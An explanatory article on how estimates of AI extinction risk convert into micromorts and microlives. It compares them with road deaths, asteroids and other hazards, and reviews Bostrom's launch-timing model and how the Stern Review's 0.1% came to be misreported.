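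Someone with no idea when the event would happen could treat the average as a fair estimate of their own risk tomorrow. Howard would have accepted this, since he took a probability to express what a person knows. But most people who give estimates have some idea of the timing. Hubinger, for instance, considers the risk from current models low, so the risk he assigns to today must be well below 29 micromorts, and the daily risk he assigns to some later years must be well above it. Converting his 10% without considering timing therefore gives a figure for today that he has more or less rejected.

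The familiar comparators involve averaging too. Spiegelhalter and Pearson's transport charts assume that each form of travel has the same risk per mile at all times. For roads, anyone can check how accurate this is. Quarterly deaths in 2025 imply that the average American's risk was 0.26 micromorts a day from January to March and 0.32 from July to September. For the first three months of 2026, NHTSA projects 7,770 deaths, or about 0.25 micromorts a day. The average for 2025 is within about 15% of all these values. There are no such counts for extinction, so the assumption of a constant rate can only rest on someone's views about how AI will develop.

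Extending a daily figure past the end of its horizon can also mislead. A constant 29 micromorts a day from now until 2100 would add up to a 54% chance of extinction. An estimate of "10% within ten years" doesn't imply this, because the person giving it may expect most of the danger to have passed by 2036.

### Other causes of death and partial catastrophes

A 5% chance of extinction by 2100 is a 5% chance of dying that way only for someone who would otherwise live to 2100. Most adults alive today would not. Somebody with 25 years left will probably die of heart disease, cancer or something else well before the horizon ends, and at a constant hazard rate their chance of dying from AI is

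1 − 0.95^(25/74) = 1.7%.

The other 3.3 percentage points fall in years this person would not have lived to see anyway. Their daily risk is still 1.9 micromorts for as long as they live, but they have about 9,100 days left, so multiplying 1.9 by all 27,000 days to 2100 overstates their total risk.

This result also depends on the timing. The person's risk could be anywhere from zero, if the whole 5% comes after 2051, to 5%, if it all falls within the next 25 years. The 1.7% figure lies between these extremes because it assumes a constant rate, and it is no better supported than that assumption.

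A lifespan of exactly 25 years is a simplification. A fuller calculation gives the person two competing hazard rates, a for extinction and b for everything else. If both stay constant over a period T, the chance that extinction is what kills them is

[a / (a + b)] × (1 − e^(−(a + b)T)).

The first factor is extinction's share of the combined hazard, and the second is the chance of dying from any cause during the period. For the estimate of 10% within ten years, a is about 0.0105 a year. Ahmad and colleagues report 111 deaths a year per 100,000 Americans aged 25 to 34, so b is 0.0011 and the formula gives 9.9%. For people aged 85 and over, b is 0.128 and the formula gives 5.7%. The true value for the older group is even lower, because their mortality keeps rising during the decade.

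The death fraction, f, is simpler to apply. Leaving it out is equivalent to setting it to 1, which assumes that an existential catastrophe kills everyone. If someone instead thinks a given person has an even chance of surviving, f is 0.5, and the daily figure for a 5% estimate falls from 1.9 to 0.95 micromorts.

Catastrophes short of extinction can also add to a person's risk. Domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, which comes to 1.1 micromorts a day. They gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which leaves roughly 9% for catastrophes with survivors, in which f is at least 0.1. If f were 0.1 in all of these, the total would rise to about 1.5 micromorts a day, and if they killed almost everyone it would be close to 4.7. These cases belong in an estimate of a person's own chance of being killed by AI, but not in an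 estimate of the chance that humanity ends.

### Mixed units of exposure

Spiegelhalter and Pearson match the unit of exposure to the activity, giving medical risks per event, transport risks per mile and leisure risks per episode, such as one scuba dive. They considered giving leisure risks per hour, but decided that this "does not seem to reflect the choices that people make". Extinction risk has no natural episode, because people don't decide each day whether to take it. The writer therefore has to choose a period, and that choice can make the risk seem almost any size.

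For the 5% estimate, the total to 2100 is 50,000 micromorts. Each of these descriptions uses correct figures:

| Description of a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 | Exposures compared |
|---|---|
| 5,000 times the risk of a general anaesthetic | 74 years and one operation |
| About 470 times the average American's yearly road risk | 74 years and one year |
| 6.5 times the average American's road risk | One day and one day |
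| A thirteenth of the average American's risk of dying | One day and one day |
| A fifth of the risk of a general anaesthetic | One day and one operation |

The same extinction risk is 5,000 times as large as the risk from the anaesthetic when counted over 74 years, and a fifth as large when counted over one day. A reader who sees only one of these comparisons cannot tell that the other was available.

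An operation is a one-off risk, so the fairest way to compare it with a daily risk is to state how often a person would need one. At 1.9 micromorts a day, the extinction risk is like having a general anaesthetic about every five days until 2100. The comparison is odd, but it includes both the size of the risk and how long it lasts.

Lifetime figures cause a less obvious error. At the average American rate, someone with 25 years left to live has about a 0.27% chance of dying on the road in that time. Comparing this with the full 5% extinction probability makes extinction look nearly 19 times as likely to kill them. Their extinction risk over the same 25 years is 1.7%, which brings the ratio back to about 6.5. The ratio changes little with the length of the period when both risks cover the same one.

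A daily risk also converts to a driving distance, which depends on the death rate used. NHTSA gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, or one micromort per 91 miles if one ignores passengers and pedestrian deaths. At that rate, 1.9 micromorts a day matches driving 170 miles every day. The distance is about 120 miles at New Mexico's rate, about 330 at Massachusetts's, and about 470 at the British rate that TRL reports, four deaths per billion vehicle miles. American roads are nearly five times as dangerous as British ones per person per day, but less than three times as dangerous per mile, largely because Americans drive further.

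Even after matching the exposures, a writer can therefore still choose a comparison that makes AI look more or less dangerous. The superforecasters' 0.14 micromorts a day is half an American's road risk and more than twice a Briton's, so an American headline could say that AI is less dangerous than driving, while a British one could say that it is more dangerous. The year of the data matters too. Howard's figure for American motor vehicle deaths, 270 micromorts a year, came from 1966, and the 2025 figure is 107. Using the old figure makes a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 look 2.6 times as dangerous as the roads, instead of 6.5 times.

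How alarming the risk sounds also depends on the cause of death it is compared with. Ahmad and colleagues counted 184,265 deaths from unintentional injuries and 694,708 from heart disease in 2025, or about 1.5 and 5.6 micromorts per American per day. At 1.9 micromorts a day, the risk of dying from extinction is higher than the risk from all accidents combined and about a third of the risk from heart disease. Both comparisons are fair, but the first will sound alarming to most people and the second may sound tolerable, although heart disease kills more Americans than any other cause.

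### A rule for stating the conversion

A converted figure should come with everything a reader needs to reverse the conversion: who gave the estimate, the event, its probability, the first and last dates of the horizon, the death fraction, and how the writer spread the hazard over time. Any comparator should cover the same length of time. The writer should give its country and year, and also the age group if it is baseline mortality. If the horizon or the death fraction is the writer's own assumption, the writer should say so.

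A statement of Hinton's figure that follows the rule might read: "If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone between October 2026 and October 2036, each person's risk averages 29 micromorts a day over the decade. The risk today may be much lower or higher. The average American's risk of dying on the roads in 2025 was 0.29 micromorts a day." To check the figure of 29, a reader can multiply it by 3,652.5 days and divide by a million, which gives a total hazard of 0.106 and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.106), or 10%.

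## Converting an extinction probability into microlives

A risk of 29 micromorts a day means the same chance of death at 35 as at 75, although the younger person has far more life to lose. Microlives account for age because they measure the expected loss of life, which is the chance of dying multiplied by the years the person would otherwise have lived.

### The link between the units

One micromort costs a person with 57 years left about one microlife, and the loss shrinks in proportion for people with fewer years. For someone with L years left,

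microlives lost = micromorts × L / 57.

A person with 45 years left therefore loses 0.79 microlives per micromort, and a person with 12 years left loses 0.21.

This formula covers a risk of dying now. A catastrophe in ten years would take away only the years after it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone exactly ten years from now, and no risk at any other time. A 35-year-old with 45 years left would lose 35 of them in the catastrophe, so the expected loss is 3.5 years, or about 61,000 microlives. A 75-year-old with 12 years left would lose only two, so the expected loss is 0.2 years, or about 3,500 microlives. Spread over the ten years, these losses are about 17 microlives a day for the younger person and one for the older.

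The figure for the 75-year-old is rough, because subtracting ten years from twelve is exact only if everyone aged 75 dies at 87. Under Gompertz's rule, nearly six in ten would reach 85, and they would then have seven years left on average. This raises the expected loss to about 0.4 years, or two microlives a day. The 35-year-old's result barely changes, since almost every 35-year-old lives to 45.

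Smoking multiplies a person's risk of death by roughly the same ratio at any age, and Spiegelhalter calculates that 20 cigarettes a day give a smoker the risk of somebody eight years older. A constant extinction risk instead adds the same amount to everyone's risk. An extra 29 micromorts a day multiplies a 35-year-old's ordinary risk by about twelve, which by the same method is equivalent to being 60. For a 75-year-old, the same increase is equivalent to being about three years older.

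### The averaging period

Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day loses 10 microlives a day, a figure Spiegelhalter calculated by spreading the smoker's loss over the rest of his life. Spreading the 35-year-old's loss of 61,000 microlives over the 41.5 years he can still expect to live gives about four a day, so the extinction risk looks less than half as bad as smoking. The figure of 17 a day makes the risk look worse than smoking because it doesn't spread the loss over the rest of his life.

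Both calculations are correct. The first describes a day during the dangerous decade, and the second an average day of the person's remaining life. The definition of a microlife doesn't determine which to use, because Spiegelhalter designed the unit for lifelong habits and warned that it does not apply to specific ages or single exposures. A writer can avoid the problem by comparing the total loss of life expectancy, which is 3.5 years for the extinction risk and 7.7 years for smoking.

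High probabilities over short periods give absurd daily figures. Klainerman cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the catastrophe came at the end of that period, the 35-year-old's expected loss would be about 29 years, or 470 microlives for each day of the three years, although a day contains only 48 half hours. In Spiegelhalter's metaphor, this person would age almost eleven days every day.

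A daily figure also makes a small chance of losing everything sound like a small but certain loss. The 35-year-old has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 35 years, but "seventeen microlives a day" suggests that he loses eight and a half hours every day.

Smoking figures are also averages, but if the estimate is right, a million smokers will actually lose about 7.7 years each on average. A million 35-year-olds facing an extinction risk will either all lose the rest of their lives or all lose nothing, so their average loss will never be 3.5 years. Anyone alive after the ten years will have lost none of the 61,000 microlives, whereas a smoker's losses accumulate.

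In his 2012 column on microlives, Spiegelhalter concluded that changes in life expectancy are a poor way to express acute risks such as a motorbike ride. Extinction would be an acute event, so by his reasoning the micromort is the better unit, even though it does not account for age.

### Gains in life expectancy

Life expectancy can go up as well as down, so microlives can also measure benefits. Spiegelhalter estimates that living in 2010 instead of 1910 gave a man 13.5 extra years, or 15 microlives a day. A writer could also express the medical benefits of AI in microlives and compare them with the risk of extinction.

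For the 35-year-old facing a 10% risk in ten years, the expected loss is 3.5 years. He has a 90% chance of surviving to benefit from AI, so AI would then need to add 3.9 years to his life for him to break even. That is about half the gain Spiegelhalter's table lists for men living in 2010 instead of 1980.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more ambitious calculation of this kind. He asks when humanity should launch superintelligence, broadly AI far more capable than any human, if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

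The simplest version of his model offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

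(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The result depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years. At a 10% risk, the possibility of extinction subtracts four years from the average person's life expectancy, while the possibility of success adds 1,224. The net gain is about 21 million microlives, or 1,460 for every day the person could otherwise expect to live. There is no medical evidence that AI could extend life this much, so the 97% limit is only as credible as the assumption about future medicine.

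The risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy also depends on age. If success added 20 years for everyone, that risk would be 31% for the 35-year-old and 63% for the 75-year-old. Bostrom likewise concludes that, other things being equal, old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

### The best time to launch

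Bostrom's fuller models allow a delay while safety research reduces the risk. If the launch happens after t years, a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

- m₀ is the ordinary death rate, 1/40 a year.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance.

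The first term is the number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting makes success more likely, but more people die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. In the adjusted model, future years are worth 3% less for each year of delay, life after success counts as twice as good, and each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before.

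| Risk if launched today | Best delay, life expectancy only | Best delay, with 3% discounting | Best delay, adjusted model | Risk at launch, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 1% |
| 5% | None | None | None | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 12.5 years | 21% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 14.1 years | 22% |

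The table has no row for a 10% risk, but under the life-expectancy formula it is best to launch immediately if research cuts that risk by 10% a year, and to wait about 19 months if research halves it every year. Launching early is also better when progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. With no safety progress, launching immediately maximises life expectancy in the model even at a 95% risk.

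Discounting future life at 3% a year lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97% to about 44%, because life centuries from now then counts for almost nothing.

Bostrom also considers the case where safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. A short pause just before deployment then achieves more than a long delay earlier. For an initial risk of 20%, the best pause ranges from none to 1.3 years across his eight scenarios. He sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

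Binder (2021) reached a similar conclusion with an earlier model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to both Bostrom's method and its likely influence. He criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today and for measuring their well-being while mostly ignoring their preferences. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

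Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion only partly answers the point about preferences. He accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But the curve in his adjusted model, applied to plain years of life, implies that someone with 40 years left should take the flip if winning would leave them with at least 102. Many people would surely refuse that bet too.

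Jan Kulveit made a related objection in the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He argued that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a sum of life-years omits these wishes. He also expected readers to quote the paper in support of faster AI development despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered, but that it could form part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He added that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one.

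In his reply, Bostrom leaves the wish for humanity to continue out of the calculation. He explains in a footnote that the risk in his model can stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A 10% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of humanity. The average person loses four years of expected life in both cases, but only the first could end the human species.

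Other participants in the same discussion questioned the list of possible outcomes. One pointed out that AI might leave most people alive in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. A calculation based on life expectancy would count those years as a gain unless the model gave them a low or negative value. Microlives have the same weakness because, as Spiegelhalter notes, they take no account of quality of life.

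Another participant asked why Bostrom gave no probability that ordinary biotechnology will extend lives within the next few decades. The omission matters because people who could expect to live much longer without superintelligence would have more to lose and less reason to hurry. In one scenario from Bostrom's tables, with a 50% initial risk, the best pause before deployment lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary mortality falls to the level he expects after a successful launch. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said it has been slow so far.

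## Earlier comparisons of extinction with everyday causes of death

By the early 1990s, astronomers were explaining the danger from asteroids by comparing global catastrophes with car and plane crashes. Other writers later made similar comparisons for extinction in general and, in 2022, for AI. All these comparisons used odds or percentages, and converting them to micromorts makes their mistakes easier to find.

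### Asteroids and plane crashes

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published a list in *Nature* of an American's chances of dying from various causes, including an asteroid or comet impact. They put the lifetime risk of dying in a plane crash at 1 in 20,000, or 50 micromorts, and in a motor vehicle accident at 1 in 100, or 10,000 micromorts. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball told readers of *The Independent* that an impact was as likely to kill them as a plane crash.

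Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, explain how they arrived at 1 in 20,000 for impacts. They were mainly concerned with objects big enough to fill the upper atmosphere with dust, which would ruin harvests around the world and starve more than a quarter of humanity. They estimated that one arrives about every 500,000 years, and assumed that it would kill 1.5 billion of the roughly 5.5 billion people then alive. A person's yearly risk is therefore

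(1 / 500,000) × (1.5 / 5.5) = about 0.5 micromorts.

This comes to about 50 micromorts over a long life, with an allowance for tsunamis from smaller impacts at sea. Morrison and colleagues gave a wide range, from 10 to 200 micromorts (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000), because nobody knew how big an impact would have to be to destroy a year's crops.

This calculation accounts for the fraction of people killed, a little over a quarter, which several later comparisons left out. Morrison and colleagues put the yearly chance that a large comet wipes out humanity at less than 1 in 100 million, or 0.01 micromorts, so at least 98% of the yearly risk came from disasters that some people would survive.

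The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* reprints the 1994 list with a different figure for impacts, 1 in 40,000. It derives this figure by assuming one global disaster every million years, half the frequency Morrison and colleagues used.

The estimate has since fallen. In *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, Chapman (2004) cut the expected toll from about 3,000 deaths a year worldwide to about 1,000, because there seemed to be fewer large asteroids than astronomers had thought and it seemed to take a larger one to cause a global disaster. By then astronomers had found 55% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide and established that none of these would hit the Earth within a century. Chapman expected that once they had found 90%, the remaining risk from impacts of all sizes would be about 155 deaths a year. For a world population of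 6.4 billion, these three tolls equal 0.5, 0.17 and 0.02 micromorts per person per year.

Plait's *Death by meteorite* (2008) reported a calculation by the astronomer Alan Harris that put the lifetime risk of death from an asteroid impact at 1 in 700,000, or 1.4 micromorts. That is about a thirty-fifth of the 1994 figure. The estimate fell because astronomers had learned much more about where the asteroids were going. A probability in Howard's sense should change in this way, since it expresses what people know. Researchers have no comparable way to reduce an AI extinction estimate, because there is no set of objects they can find and rule out one by one.

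Experts also disagreed about which causes of death to include in such comparisons. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* describes a chart that the US National Research Council published in 2010, which compared Harris's later estimate of 91 asteroid deaths a year with annual deaths from shark attacks (three to seven), earthquakes (36,000) and traffic accidents (1.2 million). The steering committee had removed climate change (150,000) from the chart, partly to avoid a distracting debate. In a dissent printed in the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the physicist Mark Boslough argued that climate change was more relevant than the causes the committee had kept, because about half of the expected asteroid deaths would come from global disasters, which kill mainly by changing the climate.

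### The chance of an impact and the chance of dying in one

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the orbits of five million asteroids over 150 years, and three of them hit the Earth. Scaled to the estimated 22,800 real objects more than 140 metres wide, this gives a 0.0091% chance of an impact each year, or about 1 in 155 over a lifetime of 71 years. The estimate is rough because it is based on only three hits. One more would raise the yearly chance to 0.012%, and one fewer would lower it to 0.006%.

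Nugent and colleagues then compared this chance of an impact with an individual's chance of suffering various misfortunes, and concluded that an impact is more likely than being struck by lightning. They explain that the impact could be anywhere on Earth, and that most people would survive most impacts. Their chart separately shows the chance of dying, with an error bar for impacts that runs from no deaths to mass extinction.

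The next table converts some of their data. For asteroid deaths it uses Harris's 91 a year, spread over 8.1 billion people.

| Event | Yearly chance that it happens, per million | Micromorts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 140 metres hits the Earth | 91 (anywhere) | 0.01 |
| Collapse of a hole dug in dry sand, US | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rabies, US | 2,400 (people treated after a bite) | 0.015 |
| Lightning strike, US | 0.9 | 0.09 |
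| Car crash with injuries, Massachusetts | 4,300 | 52 |
| Influenza, worldwide | 120,000 | 58 |

An asteroid impact is about a hundred times as likely as a given American being struck by lightning, but lightning is about eight times as likely as an asteroid to kill that person. The risk of being killed by an asteroid is close to that of being killed by digging holes on the beach, which kills about three Americans a year.

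Some journalists missed the distinction. NDTV's *Shocking Study Shows You're More Likely To Die From An Asteroid* reported that a person is more likely to die from an asteroid impact than from rabies. On these figures, rabies is slightly more likely to kill an American, though both risks are so small and uncertain that they are nearly tied.

### The extinction rate in the Stern Review

The best-known claim that extinction is more likely than a car crash is based on a number that nobody had estimated. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traces the claim's history. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, wrote the piece for a Bloomberg journalist whose editors then dropped the story.

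The number comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. To compare costs today with benefits centuries away, economists must decide how much weight to give the welfare of future people. Nicholas Stern and his team thought it wrong to give their welfare less weight merely because they will be born later, and accepted doing so only because they might never exist. They therefore assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity comes to an end, which gives welfare t years from now a weight of about e^(−0.001t).

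The assumed extinction risk of 0.1% a year stopped the model from producing infinite benefits. It did not come from any study of wars, diseases or asteroids, and it looks odd as a long-range forecast. If the risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years, which is roughly how long farming has existed.

Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Most of them worked at the Global Priorities Project, a research group linked to Oxford. Sandman considers "suggested" technically accurate but misleading. Other passages in the report did explain that nobody can reliably estimate the yearly risk. But a full-page pull-quote made the problem worse by calling the 0.1% an "estimate" and adding that, if it was correct,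 a typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

Robinson Meyer based an article in *The Atlantic*, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (29 April 2016), on this comparison. Its original text applied the claim to the average American without the "if" and stated that the Stern Review had "estimated" the 0.1%. It also converted the yearly rate into a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century (1 − 0.999^100 = 0.095) and attributed that figure to the Global Challenges Foundation, which had published the report.

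The arithmetic was correct. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction is 1,000 micromorts. Meyer gave the yearly chance of dying in a car crash as 1 in 9,395, or 106 micromorts, which makes extinction 9.4 times as likely. Sandman took the phrase "more than five times" as a sign of caution. The phrase also fits the world as a whole, where 1.2 million road deaths a year among 7.4 billion people would be about 160 micromorts per person, a ratio of about six.

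### The correction and the versions that followed

A critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern's team had never offered the 0.1% as an estimate. The Global Priorities Project accepted this, published an erratum with a link to the critic's post, and persuaded *The Atlantic* to revise the article. Sandman, who doubted that even a sound figure would move many readers, thought the group had done as much as anyone could reasonably expect.

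*The Atlantic*'s correction introduced a new error by describing the assumption as "the .01 chance of human extinction per year". Read literally, that is 1 in 100, or 10,000 micromorts a year, ten times Stern's figure. If it means 0.01%, the risk is 100 micromorts a year, slightly less than the risk from car crashes, and Meyer's opening comparison no longer holds.

Other outlets had meanwhile produced their own versions:

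- Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, an article for *Fortune*, wrote that the Stern Review "believe" the 0.1%. Geier also converted a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash to 1.2%, when it is 0.83%.
- Newser's *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash* raised the ratio to "nearly 12 times" by dividing the 9.5% for a century by the 1 in 120 for a lifetime.
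- Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* made it "at least 9.5 times".
- In July 2016, more than two months after the original article, IEET, a technology think tank, repeated the comparison but described the 0.1% more accurately as "stipulated".

Newser made a more serious mistake by defining a human extinction event as one that kills at least 10% of humanity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used that threshold for a global catastrophe, but Stern's 0.1% was for the end of humanity. If the 0.1% applied to events that kill exactly 10% of people, each person's risk would be 100 micromorts a year, again just below the risk from cars.

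People quite often mistake modelling assumptions for predictions in this way. Sandman recalls that in 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a set of assumptions about a flu pandemic through a program, which gave 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News reports presented the result as the agency's prediction. The same could happen to the probabilities that economists feed into models of AI extinction, such as the 75% and 25% cases discussed earlier.

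### Mehta's five objections

Salil Mehta, a former US Treasury analyst who writes about statistics, attacked the claim on mathematical grounds in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article*. His objections vary in quality, and he misses the most important error because he treats the 0.1% as the Oxford researchers' own result.

He is right that a risk over 100 years cannot be compared directly with a risk over the rest of a person's life, which averaged 43 more years for living Americans. This undermines Newser's "nearly 12 times" but barely affects the original comparison, which used yearly rates. Over 43 years, a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction adds up to 4.2% and the car-crash risk to 0.46%, so extinction is still about nine times as likely.

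Mehta also objects that adding a new cause of death reduces deaths from the others, since people who die in a catastrophe cannot later die in a car crash. This is true but unimportant here, because an extinction risk of 0.1% a year would lower a newborn's lifetime chance of dying on the roads by only about 4%.

His complaint about rounding is also partly right. If "0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15% a year, the chance over a century could be from 4.9% to 13.9%, so a figure of 9.5% looks more precise than it is. But even 0.05% is 500 micromorts a year, nearly five times the risk from cars. The main problem with Stern's number was the lack of evidence for it, which more decimal places would not have fixed.

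Mehta's argument depends mostly on an objection that is largely mistaken. He observes that only two events in the past 2,000 years killed at least 15% of the world's population, and infers that the risk must start low and rise over the coming century, as in a Poisson distribution. He therefore cuts the 0.1% to a third, then takes two thirds of that because people live less than 100 years, which leaves about 0.02%.

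A Poisson process, the standard model for rare and independent events, has a constant hazard rate, so the risk does not start low. The hazard may rise for other reasons, but Mehta gives none. His second reduction is wrong because the length of a person's life has no effect on a yearly rate. He claims that his adjustments bring the risk of extinction down to that of car crashes, but 0.02% is 200 micromorts a year, nearly double the risk from car crashes.

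Two events in 2,000 years is also a frequency of 0.1% a year, the same figure he was disputing. He could have made a better argument from the same historical evidence, which is that those events killed only a fraction of humanity. If such an event kills 15% of people, a frequency of 0.1% a year gives each person a risk of 150 micromorts a year instead of 1,000, and 150 is much closer to the risk from cars.

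Mehta also objects that the researchers relied on unlikely scenarios such as six degrees of warming. This objection does not affect the comparison, because Stern's team did not derive the 0.1% from a climate scenario.

### Ord's 1 in 6

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian member of parliament, revived the comparison in his 2021 book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* According to the publisher's description, a typical American has a 1 in 6 chance of dying from a catastrophic event such as nuclear war, bioterrorism or out-of-control AI, which is 15 times the chance of dying in a car crash and 31 times the chance of being murdered.

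The 1 in 6 figure comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave it as the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He thought AI was the largest source of that risk, at 1 in 10. Unlike Stern's team, Ord offered his figure as an estimate. In micromorts, 1 in 6 is 167,000 for the century, or about 1,800 a year at a constant hazard rate. A fifteenth of 167,000 is 11,000 micromorts, or 1 in 90, for a lifetime of car travel.

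Ord's figure is the probability of an existential catastrophe, not a person's chance of dying. His definition includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a lasting global tyranny, and people could live through either. If a given person had an even chance of surviving such a catastrophe, the 167,000 micromorts would fall to about 83,000.

There is also an error in the other direction. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. It would still kill about one person in eight, so it belongs in any estimate of the typical American's chance of dying in a catastrophe. Whether the true figure is above or below 1 in 6 depends on how likely such wars and pandemics are, and Ord did not intend his estimate to settle that question.

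The periods do not match either. An American who lives for 79 years faces only 79 of the hundred years that Ord's estimate covers. At a constant hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in that time is 13.4%. This is about 12 times the risk of dying in a car crash, instead of 15, and the ratio falls to about 6 if half the people survive. For anyone who accepts Ord's estimate, extinction still looks much more dangerous than driving, but the size of the difference is unreliable.

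### A young man's risk of dying from AI

In 2022 a 23-year-old man in the UK, posting under a pseudonym on an online forum, calculated that AI was his most likely reason to die young. He wanted to show that people can worry about AI for their own sake, without first accepting any theory about the value of future generations. The calculation covered 30 years and had three inputs:

- The chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, arrives in each year. He took this from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy.
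- A 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives, from Carlsmith's report.
- The chance of dying at each age, from UK life tables.

The 7.9% is the product of Carlsmith's last five steps, without the 65% chance that building such systems becomes feasible. Multiplying 7.9% by the chance of AGI within 30 years gave a 3.7% risk of death from AI, so Cotra's forecasts must have put the chance of AGI by 2052 at about 47%. The life tables gave a 5.3% risk from what he called natural causes, which in fact meant every ordinary cause, including accidents. The share due to AI is therefore

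3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%.

He faced about 37,000 micromorts from AI and 53,000 from everything else over the 30 years, or about 3.4 and 4.8 a day on average. Both figures cover the same person and period, so this is a better comparison than Leigh's or Newser's.

The 41% is the probability that, if this man dies within 30 years, AI is the cause. As he acknowledged, this share depends heavily on the period chosen. Over a long enough period, his risk of dying from ordinary causes approaches 100%, while his risk from AI can never exceed 7.9%. A headline that gave only the 41% could easily leave readers thinking that AI had a 41% chance of killing him.

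Like Leigh, he treated existential catastrophe as death, though Carlsmith's steps end with humanity losing power. If he had an even chance of surviving that, his risk of dying from AI would fall to 18,500 micromorts and AI's share of early deaths to 26%. The claim that AI is the most likely single cause of early death depends less on this assumption. He estimated that no other cause accounted for more than a quarter of ordinary early deaths, or about 13,000 micromorts. AI remains the most likely cause as long as the chance of dying in such a catastrophe is above about 36%.

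The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe happens in the year AGI arrives. If AI systems took a decade or two to gain control, part of the 3.7% would fall outside the 30 years. Cotra and Carlsmith also forecast slightly different technologies, so multiplying their probabilities is only roughly valid.

Other inputs would have raised the result. Carlsmith's later overall estimate was more than 10%. With the chance of feasibility still at 65%, that would make the conditional probability at least 15% and the young man's risk from AI about 7%, higher than his risk from all ordinary causes together. His own guess was higher still, with a 25% chance of catastrophe given AGI and a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, which implies at least 125,000 micromorts by 2052. He warned, however, that nearly everyone who had seriously analysed these questions was already inclined to worry about AI, so the published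 numbers might be much too high.

After a reader's comment, he added a correction about other catastrophes. Life tables describe recent years, so they leave out nuclear war and engineered pandemics on a scale that has not occurred. He had assumed that these risks were negligible beside AI because they seemed much less likely to end humanity. But a disaster that kills between 10% and 50% of people is more plausible than one that kills everybody, and it can add a lot to an individual's risk of dying. For example, a 10% chance over 30 years of a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity would add 20,000 micromorts, more than half his figure for AI. Commenters also argued over whether he should have given error ranges, since the AI figures, unlike the life tables, are not based on counted deaths.

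No well-known successor to this calculation seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, in micromorts or otherwise. Most coverage of AI extinction risk in those years quoted a percentage without comparing it with everyday causes of death.

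## The price of a micromort and its limit for large risks

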